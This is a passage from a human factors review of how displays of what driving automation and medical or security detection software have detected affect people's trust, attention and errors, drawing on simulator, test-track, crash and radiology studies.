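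Each participant saw vehicles and pedestrians marked with boxes, with colour, with both or with neither. They watched seven computer-generated scenes from the car's front camera, each ending with the car stopping. In one, a parked car blocked the road and pedestrians were crossing around it. In another, a crowd of pedestrians prevented the car from turning right.

The researchers expected colouring to be more informative than boxes. If one box surrounds several pedestrians, an assistant cannot tell whether the software has detected all of them or only one. The researchers also argue that colouring shows why the software identified an object. But colouring only shows which pixels the software assigned to the object, not which features led it to classify the object as a pedestrian.

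These are the average scores on five-point scales:

| | No display | Boxes | Colours | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and predictability | 3.13 | 3.18 | 3.17 | 3.08 |
| Trust | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.20 | 3.16 |
| Complacency questionnaire | 2.82 | 2.75 | 3.14 | 3.03 |

The displays had no significant effect on understanding (p = 0.41), trust (p = 0.75) or self-rated situation awareness in any of the seven scenes. The study was large enough for its results to make a big effect on understanding unlikely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for boxes compared with no display, estimated from the reported averages and spread, runs from about −0.2 to 0.3 points.

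The complacency questionnaire asked how people felt about monitoring automation and about letting it reduce their workload. Scores differed significantly across the four groups (p = 0.042), but no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

The direction of the effect is also unclear, because the paper does not state whether a higher score means more complacency or less, and neither reading fits everything in its discussion. The discussion describes complacency as lowest with colours, but also describes the two groups without boxes as the least complacent. If higher scores meant more complacency, people with colours would have been the most complacent, because they had the highest score. If higher scores meant less complacency, people with both displays would have been less complacent than people with none, who were one of the two groups without boxes.

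Other details are also inconsistent. The groups in the tables total 109 people rather than 114, and the reported spread of ages is too large for the reported range of 18 to 47. The complacency result is therefore not a sound basis for choosing between boxes and colours.

Brandt and colleagues offer several reasons for the lack of other effects. Participants had no task to perform, saw only the front camera's view and received no technical explanation of the graphics. The researchers also note that viewers saw a perfect system. The displays therefore had no detection limits to reveal, which was how the researchers had expected them to lower trust.

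### Fog and rain

The scenes may also have been too easy. Brandt and colleagues suggest that remote assistants may benefit from visualizations mainly in bad weather, when other road users are hard to see in the video. They cite a 2025 study by Schrank and colleagues, in which visualizations improved situation awareness in conditions such as fog or rain.

An earlier experiment found a benefit in clear weather as well as in fog. Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll (2018), in *Catch My Drift*, had 32 people ride through a simulated city in a car they could not control. They rode in clear weather and in fog that limited visibility to about 50 metres, with and without a windscreen display of what the car had detected and what it was doing. The researchers blanked the simulation several times during each ride and asked questions such as where other cars were coming from and why the car had braked.

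| Share of possible points | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 50% | 70% |
| Fog | 39% | 65% |

The display raised scores by 20 percentage points in clear weather and 26 in fog. The difference between these gains was not significant (p = 0.42), so the experiment does not show that the display was more useful in fog. Hazards appeared suddenly in every ride, which may explain why the display helped even in clear weather. People needed less help spotting road users in Brandt's scenes.

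The scoring may have favoured the display. When asked to identify threats, participants gained points for real ones but lost none for marking harmless objects. A display that made them mark more objects of every kind could have raised their scores without helping them tell threats from harmless objects.

If fog also made a real car's detector miss more pedestrians, the display would be least reliable when people needed it most.

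### Detection icons in a production car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, tested whether people understand the displays of a production level 2 car. In *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation*, Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people videos from the driver's viewpoint that included the instrument panel of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class. Half saw a simple layout and half a complex one, and half received an introduction to the display beforehand. After each video, the researchers asked them what had happened.

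The introduction, but not the choice of layout, helped people recognise when automatic lane centring was temporarily inactive and understand why. Neither helped people recognise that the adaptive cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead, recognise that it had initially failed to detect one, or understand why it had failed.

In a production car, the failure to detect a vehicle corresponds to a missing box. The participants watched a video instead of driving, so they had more attention to spare than a driver would, but a basic introduction still did not make them better at recognising the failure. The experiment compared two layouts, so it does not show how well people would have done without a detection icon. Boxes over the road might also be easier to interpret than an icon on the instrument panel.

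Mueller and colleagues also found that people were more accurate when they used valid sources of information in the display, so training might work better if it taught people which icon to check and what its absence means.

### The limits of ratings without control

Watching is close to the real experience of a passenger in a level 4 car. The passenger's main decision is whether to ride at all, so it is useful to know whether a display makes them feel safe. Online studies are also practical for comparing many designs. In the first of their 2023 studies, Colley and colleagues compared twelve ways of drawing predicted and planned paths, with 280 viewers, and found no significant differences in trust or mental workload, either among the twelve or between them and no display.

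Stated trust is harder to interpret when nothing is at stake. Lee and See define trust as involving something to lose, and someone watching a video at home cannot be hurt by the car. Colley and colleagues defend the method by citing an experiment that compared passengers' experiences on a monitor, in a simulator and in a real vehicle. Most but not all of the effects also appeared on the monitor.

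Self-ratings of situation awareness are a poor substitute for testing it. Lindemann and colleagues collected both. Without the display, people who rated their awareness higher tended to score higher on the test, but the correlation was weak (0.38). With the display, overall ratings and test scores were not significantly correlated, although both were higher on average, so the display helped. The gains in self-rated awareness in the 2021 studies may therefore overstate or understate what viewers had noticed.

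Researchers also cannot infer from these ratings how a level 2 driver would act. In their 2021 and 2022 papers, Colley and his co-authors expected passengers with greater situation awareness to be less inclined to take control, and counted this as an advantage. At level 2, being less inclined to take control is an advantage only when the car is driving safely. The simulator experiments showed that better awareness or understanding does not reliably lead to better interventions.

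Even a perfect measure of trust could not reveal calibration if the detector never made a mistake. Suppose that people without a display expect a car to recognise 80 per cent of pedestrians. One display gives them accurate information about the detector, while another simply has reassuring graphics:

| Detector's true success rate | Expected without a display | Expected with an informative display | Expected with a reassuring display |
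|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 100% | 95% |
| 60% | 80% | 60% | 95% |

With the flawless detector, both displays make people's expectations higher and more accurate. Only the poor detector shows that one of the displays would mislead people. This is why the rise in trust in the first 2021 study is not evidence of calibration, and why Brandt's study could not test whether people would notice a detector's limits.

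Recorded drives with real detectors let viewers see genuine mistakes, but the software that made those mistakes was not driving the car. A person drove in the 2023 recording, so viewers who rated the car's steering and braking were rating a human driver. The researchers had no automated car whose ability they could compare with viewers' trust.

Colley and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that testing calibration would require measuring the car's capability and comparing different levels of it. Online videos are well suited to this because researchers could process the same footage with a strong and a weak detector, then ask viewers which pedestrians each detector would miss. The two videos would differ only in their graphics, so any difference in viewers' answers or trust would have to come from the display.

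## Evidence from test tracks, public roads and crash investigations

Drivers in a simulator know that a crash can't hurt them. They face more risk on test tracks and public roads, but researchers have less control there over what the car detects and when it fails. On a Swedish test track, drivers looked straight at an obstacle and still drove into it, which is the most awkward result for supporters of perception displays.

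### Eyes on the obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments in which 106 people supervised a highly reliable automated car. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyses how 76 of these drivers responded in the last seconds before an obstacle.

Each of the 76 drivers sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car along a closed rural road at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat controlled the Volvo in place of the automation, a method researchers call Wizard of Oz. After 30 minutes, the car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

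Before the drive, 16 of the drivers had read instructions and 60 had received classroom training. Both groups learned that they had to supervise the car continuously and that there were things it could not handle, including objects in the lane. Anyone who looked away for too long or too often received a reminder.

Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed with their eyes on the object. Given the size of the group, the true rate could plausibly be between 19 and 39 per cent. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference, since 9 of the 30 with that requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46.

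Afterwards, the drivers rated how much they had trusted the automation to deal with the object. Four gave middling ratings. The table compares the rest, using median times before the car reached the object:

| | Low trust (26 drivers) | High trust (46 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First visible surprise | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| Hands on the wheel, if not there already | 2.4 s | 1.2 s |
| Started to steer | 1.9 s | 1.1 s |
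| Crashed | 0 | 21 |

The object was briefly visible over a crest, 11 seconds ahead, before the car in front hid it again. Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, but drivers with high trust then waited longer to act. At 70 km/h, a car travels another 16 metres if the driver steers 0.8 seconds later. A third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, and none of them braked.

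Of the drivers who crashed, 95 per cent said they had expected the car to act. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they answered after the crash, and hitting the object may well have led them to conclude that they had trusted the car too much. Most of the drivers who avoided the object had also expected the car to act, or had been unsure. Attention also mattered. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis in which 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour.

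### What a display could have added

These 21 drivers were already looking at the obstacle, so remedies that only help people see it, such as reminders to watch the road or boxes that merely draw attention to other road users, would have done little for them. Of the six steps from looking at a display to braking, the drivers had difficulty with one that comes after noticing the hazard, which is realising that the car will not respond.

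A perception display might help with that, because a missing box would contradict the belief that the car had the bag under control. Neither paper tested this. Drivers would have had about three seconds after the car in front moved away, and those with low trust typically started to steer after about one. To react as quickly, a driver with high trust would have had to notice within that second that the bag had no box and work out what this meant. The earlier glimpse offered more time, but the bag was then 206 metres away, and a missing box might only have meant that it was still out of range.

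A display could also have made things worse. If the car had detected the bag but was not designed to brake for it, a box on the display would have confirmed the drivers' mistaken expectation that the car would brake.

Doing nothing is sometimes the right response. In *Do you trust me?*, a Wizard of Oz study, a car swerved around a sudden hazard, and most participants let it, after only a couple of hours of driving on public roads. The researchers took this as a sign of trust, though they did not ask about trust in a questionnaire. The participants behaved much like the Swedish drivers who crashed, but their car could avoid the hazard. To be useful in such moments, a display has to help drivers tell which situation they are in before the outcome is clear.

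### Experience, instruction and trust

Instructions did not counteract the effect of half an hour of faultless automation on the 21 drivers. An experiment published in 2026 also tested instruction against experience, in 55 people who had never used level 2 automation. Before a 15-minute motorway drive, some received minimal instructions, some learned mainly what the system could do, and the rest learned mainly about its limits.

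Trust rose in all three groups, and the type of instruction did not affect the size of the increase. Drivers who had learned about the system's capabilities monitored its interface more and took over faster than those who had learned about its limits, but no faster than those with minimal instructions. Drivers whose trust rose more also tended to mind-wander more.

A perception display has an advantage over a lesson before the drive because it gives the driver information while their trust is forming. But when the detector works well, nearly all of that information is reassuring. An hour of correctly placed boxes could raise trust faster than an hour of smooth driving alone, and the driver may not have seen the detector miss anything before a miss that matters.

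Drivers do adjust to some risks without such help. In *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021) put 14 people in a Toyota running openpilot, open-source software that adds automated steering and speed control to ordinary cars. On a straight test track, they did phone tasks until a takeover request sounded. While reading, they looked up at the road about once every four seconds at 30 km/h and every three seconds at 50 km/h. Gaze and reaction times depended strongly on the task, but trust ratings showed no significant overall difference between tasks. Tracking drivers' gaze may therefore detect changes in reliance that a questionnaire misses. However, each automated run lasted only 30 seconds before the request, so the experiment provides little evidence about long journeys.

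### A display of detected bends

The carmaker Opel and its research partners studied a display meant to reveal mistakes in automatic steering. It showed any bend the car had detected ahead, so that a driver who saw a straight road on the display but a bend through the windscreen would know to take the wheel. *HMI for anticipation of upcoming curvature in automated lateral control*, by Rittger, Wiedemann and colleagues, describes two studies on German roads, each with 24 people. The participants sat in the left-hand seat of a right-hand-drive car and wore a hat with a side flap that hid the real driver.

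The first study had no display. Participants pressed a button whenever they would have wanted to check one, and in most of the 29 bends, the majority did. Rittger and colleagues caution that people may have pressed it because a gong had just announced the bend.

The second study compared two ways of drawing the bend. One used only the bend's radius, while the other also used the car's speed to show how strong the sideways force would be. Participants preferred the version based on radius and rated it as more useful. When they adjusted the drawing themselves with a slider, they set it according to the shape of the road, regardless of the car's speed.

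Their preference makes sense for checking perception, since a driver can compare a shape with the road at a glance. But the preferred display doesn't show whether a car that has correctly detected a bend will enter it too fast. One bend, with a radius of 138 metres, looked the same on the display at 80 and at 100 km/h, although the sideways acceleration rose from 3.2 to 5.0 metres per second squared. Drivers may therefore prefer a display that resembles what they can already see, even if another version would better help them judge whether the car will cope.

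In both studies, recorded locations rather than a working detector triggered the pictures, so the car never misread a bend. The participants also could not steer. The studies are evidence of what people want from such a display, but they did not test whether people would catch a mistake with it. Rittger and colleagues note that the Tesla Model S already showed the shape of the road ahead, but that it was unclear whether or how drivers used this information.

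### What owners report

Owners of production cars have had far longer to get used to these displays. For *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021) surveyed drivers online. They recruited many through Tesla charging stations and owners' clubs, and others from Toyota's European staff. One statement in the survey was that the road users, road borders and markings detected by the car were always clear to the driver.

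| Statement | Average out of 5 | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| I always know when the car is in partly automated mode | 4.42 | 89% |
| I monitor the car's performance most of the time | 4.34 | 88% |
| I can trust my partly automated car | 3.97 | 77% |
| What the car has detected is always clear to me | 3.80 | 70% |

Owners were less sure of what their car had detected than of whether the automation was on. Fifteen per cent disagreed that it was always clear what the car had detected. Those who found the display clear may still have been mistaken, since nobody checked whether they could name an object their car had missed. The answers also came from owners of many makes of car, with different displays.

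Nordhoff and colleagues had planned to use this statement to help measure how well the car keeps its driver engaged. They dropped it because the answers did not fit closely enough with those to the other items, so the survey's model does not show whether owners with a clearer view of the detections trusted their cars more. Respondents also evaluated six interfaces from Cadillac, Toyota and Tesla, but the researchers left those answers for a later analysis.

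A second paper from the survey, *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers…* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to linking detection with trust. Among 628 regular users, those who agreed more strongly that their car detected lane markings also trusted it more (standardised coefficient 0.38). The coefficient was 0.33 for smooth acceleration and braking, but only 0.12 for detecting the car ahead. Nearly everyone agreed that their car detected the vehicle ahead, so their answers varied too little to explain much of the difference in trust.

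A driver can learn that the car has detected the lane from an icon on the dashboard or from the way it steers, and the survey did not separate the two. Trust may also affect the answers, because people who like their car tend to rate all its abilities highly. The statistical model that produced these coefficients scored 0.83 on an index of how well it fitted the data, below the researchers' own minimum of 0.90.

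The survey also gives some evidence that trust guides reliance on the road. About 76 per cent of the regular users said they switched the automation off when they did not trust it, but only 22 per cent said they did so when they noticed they were getting sleepy. A driver who is getting sleepy is also less likely to notice a gap in a display.

None of these road and survey studies compares drivers of the same production car with and without its perception display, so none isolates the display's effect on gaze, disengagements or trust. They also do not follow owners over months, unlike Beggiato and colleagues' study of adaptive cruise control.

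### Three crashes into stopped vehicles

Unlike surveys, crash investigations can sometimes establish where a driver was looking and what the car was doing. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigation agency, examines two crashes involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's level 2 system, in hands-free mode.

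In San Antonio, Texas, one night in February 2024, one of the cars, a Ford, hit a stationary Honda in the middle lane at 75 mph (120 km/h). A driver ahead had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered, and the Honda's driver died.

A camera on the steering column tracked the Ford driver's gaze. In the last five seconds before the crash, while the car covered about 167 metres, he looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds. He spent most of the rest looking at the central screen, where he had been following directions to a charging station. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. The discrepancy between his account and the camera data is a reason for caution about the survey, in which 88 per cent of owners said they monitored their car most of the time.

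The car had alerted him twice to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. But its timer allowed five seconds of looking away and reset after a forward glance of 0.2 seconds, so the system classed him as attentive in the final five seconds. Unlike the Swedish drivers, who had looked at the obstacle without realising that they needed to act, this driver hardly looked at the road.

Nobody knows what the car had detected, so it is unclear whether a perception display would have revealed the problem. The module that should have saved this information recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. If the sensors missed the Honda, a display would have shown an empty lane, and a driver could have noticed the error only by looking up at the road, where he would have seen the Honda itself.

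The sensors may instead have detected the Honda. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a detected vehicle that it has never detected moving. Ford chose this to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges that the sensors mistake for stopped cars. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph threshold. A perception display could therefore have drawn an accurate box around the Honda while the cruise control did not slow down for it. At 60 mph, the same box might have appeared just before the car slowed down.

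Automatic emergency braking is a separate function without that speed restriction, but it requires high confidence from the camera and radar together. Ford told NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach the confidence needed to brake in such conditions. A display with a lower confidence threshold than the brakes would show drivers vehicles that the car was not going to brake for. The display would need to show the car's planned response to each object, or its planned path, to expose this kind of failure.

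The other Ford crashed in Philadelphia in March 2024, at 72 mph in a work zone with a limit of 45. It hit two stopped cars that another driver had just swerved around, and two people died. NTSB concluded that alcohol had impaired the Ford's driver, that cannabis may have worsened the impairment, and that her phone had probably distracted her. The monitoring camera could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. A display that relies on an alert person to compare it with the road is little help to a driver in this state.

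The NTSB describes icons on the Ford's instrument panel that distinguish hands-free from hands-on mode, but it does not describe a picture of the surrounding traffic, so the two crashes do not test a perception display. A fatal Tesla crash in Yokohama, Japan, in 2018 comes closer to such a test. According to Kitazaki, Akamatsu and colleagues (2023), in *The mock civil trial for a hypothetical crash caused by a vehicle*, the Tesla was following a car that changed lanes to avoid the scene of an earlier collision. The Tesla, with Autopilot on, then accelerated into the people and vehicles in its path, killing a motorcyclist.

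The car probably had a perception display, since Carsten and Martens described one in Tesla's cars that same year. The crash is only weak evidence against such displays, because Kitazaki and colleagues do not report what was on the screen, and the victim's family alleged that the driver was inattentive and drowsy. The Japanese criminal court did not decide whether Autopilot was defective, because it was unclear whether the detector had malfunctioned or reached a limit of its design.

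All three crashes involved stationary obstacles that a driver ahead had just avoided, as on the Swedish test track. A human factors expert in the mock trial suggested that such obstacles surprise drivers because a car that reliably detects the vehicle ahead can lead its driver to assume that it will detect anything. Boxes that appear around every car would strengthen this impression unless the driver also noticed the objects that never get one.

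### What cars have to show

Regulators have focused on telling drivers whether the system is on and whether they are watching the road. UN Regulation 171, for example, lets carmakers decide whether to show detected objects.

The United States has no federal guidelines for how carmakers should implement level 2 systems, and NTSB wants the government to issue some. Its six new recommendations focus on better driver monitoring, limits on speeding, emergency braking that drivers cannot switch off while using BlueCruise, and better crash data. None of them is about showing drivers what the car has detected. NTSB notes that Euro NCAP in Europe and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States already test driver monitoring more strictly than US regulators require. A 2021 paper by Nordhoff and colleagues describes an earlier assessment of driver engagement. The criteria it lists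 include whether the car shows clearly that the system is on, monitors the driver and lets the driver steer along with the system, but not whether it shows detected objects.

Experts and lawyers in Japan staged a mock trial to explore who would be liable if a level 2 car accelerated towards an object that the vehicle ahead had just avoided. The court found no defect in the car's design but ordered the manufacturer and dealer to pay about 40 per cent of the damages because they had explained the car's limits poorly. The verdict has no legal force. Explanation also did not keep the Swedish drivers from crashing, although they had learned about exactly this limit beforehand.

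The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviews 59 academic studies of level 2 driving published since 2017. Drivers often overestimated what their cars could do, trusted them more with familiarity, and paid less attention when they trusted them too much. The review recommends clearer and more intuitive interfaces, along with driver monitoring and training. It supports better displays in general, but does not show that displaying detected objects improves safety.

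The Department for Transport also warns against relying too much on this research when regulating newer systems that start manoeuvres themselves, and calls for long-term studies of people using their own cars. Carmakers are well placed to run these studies. With owners' consent, Ford already records when drivers look away from the road and when the car changes driving mode, so a company with a perception display could switch it off in a random half of its cars and compare the two groups over several months. Crash investigators would need a record of which objects the car had detected and what its screen was showing. The list of data that the NTSB wants every level 2 car to save includes alerts, faults and whether the system was engaged, but does not mention detected objects or the screen's contents.

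## Detection marks shown to doctors, baggage screeners and robot operators

Doctors and baggage screeners often work with software that marks suspicious areas on an image. Like a driver with a perception display, they see the scene and the system's detections at the same time. The main difference is that a doctor or screener makes the decision and uses the marks as an aid, while a level 2 driver watches a system that acts by itself.

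A driver relies on the car by leaving it in charge, whereas a doctor relies on detection software by agreeing with it, which means investigating what it marks and passing over what it doesn't. The marks are also the software's entire output, so a correct mark can't hide planning errors the way a correct box on a car's display can.

### Boxes on live colonoscopy video

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly pulls it back while searching the bowel wall for growths called polyps. Many polyps are harmless, but a type called an adenoma can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides whether to remove the suspected polyp. The software can't mark a polyp hidden behind a fold until the doctor steers the camera to it.

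Researchers usually measure success by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients in which the rate was 59.1 per cent with the software and 46.6 per cent without it. The rate was significantly higher with the software for experts, who had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, but not for less experienced doctors.

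In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found the opposite. Their 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using the software, while using it and after giving it up. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before | With boxes | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
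| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with the boxes was significant. Their later figure of 36.3 per cent was not significantly higher than their first figure once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors.

Both trials used the same product and the same definition of experience, but they counted different things. According to the 2026 review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, the software mainly helps doctors find very small polyps. Experts may already find most of the larger ones, so their improvement would show up in the Danish count but not in the Norwegian one. This doesn't explain why the less experienced Danish doctors did not improve significantly, though there may have been too few of them to detect an improvement.

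The review also reports a 39 per cent increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, a mostly harmless type. These removals correspond to a driver's needless interventions. Nobody yet knows whether finding more tiny polyps prevents deaths from cancer.

### Working without the boxes again

Doctors who get used to the boxes may become worse at finding adenomas without them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, summarises a 2025 study of this by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software, before and after it came into routine use. The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 per cent) in the three months before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6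 to 10.5).

The researchers did not assign patients at random, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall. For example, doctors may have used the software for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer adenomas to find in the unassisted group.

Pedersen and colleagues found no such decline after their doctors stopped using the software. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes both a fall to about 23 per cent and a rise to about 31 per cent, so the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a decline nearly as large as the one in Poland.

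If the decline is real, a change in how doctors search could be the cause. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* describes a study by Lami and colleagues of 18 doctors, in which those who looked more at the edges of the picture tended to find more polyps. A doctor who waits for boxes might look at the edges less, though the study did not test this. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* describes a method that could test it, in which researchers record gaze every 30 milliseconds and discard the time spent on polyps, leaving only the search. Comparing such recordings with and without boxes would show whether the boxes change how doctors search.

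### Radiologists and wrong marks

In radiology, researchers can choose images with a known diagnosis and then give readers the wrong AI result. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked radiologists which of 90 chest X-rays needed a follow-up scan. Half the X-rays showed lung cancer. The radiologists read them once without AI and three more times with results that they thought came from real software. In fact, the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong. Five radiologists' decisions went into the analysis:

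| | No AI | AI label | AI label and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer that the AI labelled normal (4 X-rays) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| Wanted a scan for a healthy patient that the AI labelled abnormal (8 X-rays) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

The boxes appeared only on X-rays labelled abnormal, so the four missed cancers never had one. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort they could then put into the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain the lower error rate. Each figure for missed cancers comes from only 20 readings.

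The radiologists' decisions also depended on whether they thought the AI result would stay in the patient's file. The table's AI columns cover sessions in which they thought it would. When they thought it would be deleted, they wanted needless scans less often (80.5 per cent, against 86.0 with the same labels kept on file). A radiologist who overrules the software on record may worry about having to defend the decision later, a pressure that drivers don't face.

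Automation bias also affects experienced readers. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with commercial software, which had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set. The median share of those 14 that readers caught fell from 71 per cent without the software to 39 per cent with it, or from about ten cancers to between five and six.

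False marks did less harm. Among normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly passed rose from 21 to 39 per cent with AI. Low suspicion scores may have reassured the readers. Each mark had a score out of 100, and the software showed every area that scored 10 or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

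Less experienced radiologists seem to be more easily swayed by false marks. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false mark. The three least experienced rated the falsely marked places as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The three most experienced gave that rating 19 times both with and without AI. But the least experienced also gained most from correct marks, finding every aneurysm with AI and 69 per cent without it.

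The overall benefit of marks depends on how often they are right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), readers saw the AI's decision and a heatmap, which colours the regions that influenced that decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the feedback would improve average accuracy if the AI were right in more than 26 per cent of cases. For the students among the readers, who were more easily misled, the threshold would be 42 per cent. However, average accuracy counts all errors equally, even though a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary scan.

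### Where readers look

A reader can miss an unmarked cancer by never looking at it, or by looking at it and deciding it is harmless. Eye tracking can help tell these two errors apart.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that people search unmarked areas less. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI, their gaze covered 9.5 per cent of the breast area instead of 11.1 per cent. They spent longer looking at the cancers and were more accurate overall. Searching less can therefore be efficient when the marks are usually right, but average accuracy can improve even if radiologists do worse on the few cancers that the software misses.

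The pilot study *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs when the display included boxes. The comparison used only X-rays with a correct box, so it doesn't show how the radiologists searched when the box was missing. They also read every X-ray with boxes before reading it without them, and may have worked faster the second time because they knew the images.

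Their error rates reveal large differences between the three readers:

| Tumours missed | Correct box: without display | Correct box: with display | No box: without display | No box: with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 30% | 17% | 5 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Radiologist 2 | 18% | 1% | 4 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Radiologist 3 | 36% | 15% | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

All three radiologists missed fewer of the tumours that had a box, but only Radiologist 2 missed more of the tumours that had no box. Radiologist 2 agreed with the software on 95 per cent of all the X-rays and was the fastest reader. A group average would have hidden how heavily this one radiologist relied on the boxes.

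In the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 places per second when the AI had missed the cancer, compared with 0.47 without AI. This 6 per cent drop seems too small to explain why readers missed about twice as many of these cancers as without AI. They probably looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them. Their pauses also became slightly shorter. AuntMinnie links this to missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract links it to false marks.

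### Searching before seeing the marks

If marks draw attention away from everything else, it might help to show them later. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) tested this with students who had learned to recognise a cancer on a mammogram. One image in ten contained a cancer. Of every 100 cancers, 60 had a correct mark, 20 had a mark in the wrong place and 20 had no mark.

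In the first experiment, the students missed most cancers when there was no mark. They missed fewer when the mark was in the wrong place, perhaps because any mark made them suspicious of the image. In the second experiment, 20 students answered before seeing the marks and could then change their answers. They missed fewer cancers than when the marks appeared immediately, without raising more false alarms.

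In the first experiment, when students could choose whether to see the marks, they asked for them on only 34 per cent of images. They missed 32 per cent of cancers, compared with 26 per cent when the marks appeared automatically, but raised fewer false alarms.

Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, likewise advises doctors to form their own reading before opening the AI's output. But Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, which found that people who knew marks would follow covered less of the image in their first search than people who had no marks. They may have relied on the software to catch what they missed.

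Telling people how accurate the software is does not solve the problem either. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, tested 645 people without medical training. Some were told that the marks would highlight the cancer 33, 67 or 83 per cent of the time, and others saw the same marks without being told. Knowing the percentage did not reduce missed cancers, and it increased false alarms for the two less accurate systems.

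The percentages were easy to misread. At the 83 per cent level, the software marked 10 of the 12 cancers, but it also marked 47 healthy images and put one mark in the wrong place on an image with a cancer. Only 10 of its 58 marks, or 17 per cent, were right. Someone who took "83 per cent" to mean that most marks were right would have trusted them far too much. People need to know how often marks are right to calibrate their trust in a mark, and how often the software misses something to calibrate their trust in an unmarked image.

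Strong warnings have worked better. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that mild warnings changed little. When the marks were wrong, explicitly telling people not to use them reduced missed cancers and false alarms, but only false alarms fell when cancers were rarer. People still relied too much on the marks in all of the paper's experiments.

### Boxes or automatic decisions at the airport

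Airport screeners look for bombs, guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Some use a detector that draws a red frame around possible explosives. Airports can let the screener judge whether each alarm is correct, or send every flagged bag straight to colleagues who open it or test it for traces of explosives.

*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared both arrangements with unaided screening at two international airports. Sending the bags on automatically led to the best detection, but also to slightly more false alarms. To see why, suppose that the detector catches 80 per cent of bombs, and that screeners believe 90 per cent of its correct alarms and find half of the bombs it misses. If the screeners judge the alarms themselves, they stop 82 per cent of bombs (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). If the airport opens every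 bag with an alarm, it stops 90 per cent (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5).

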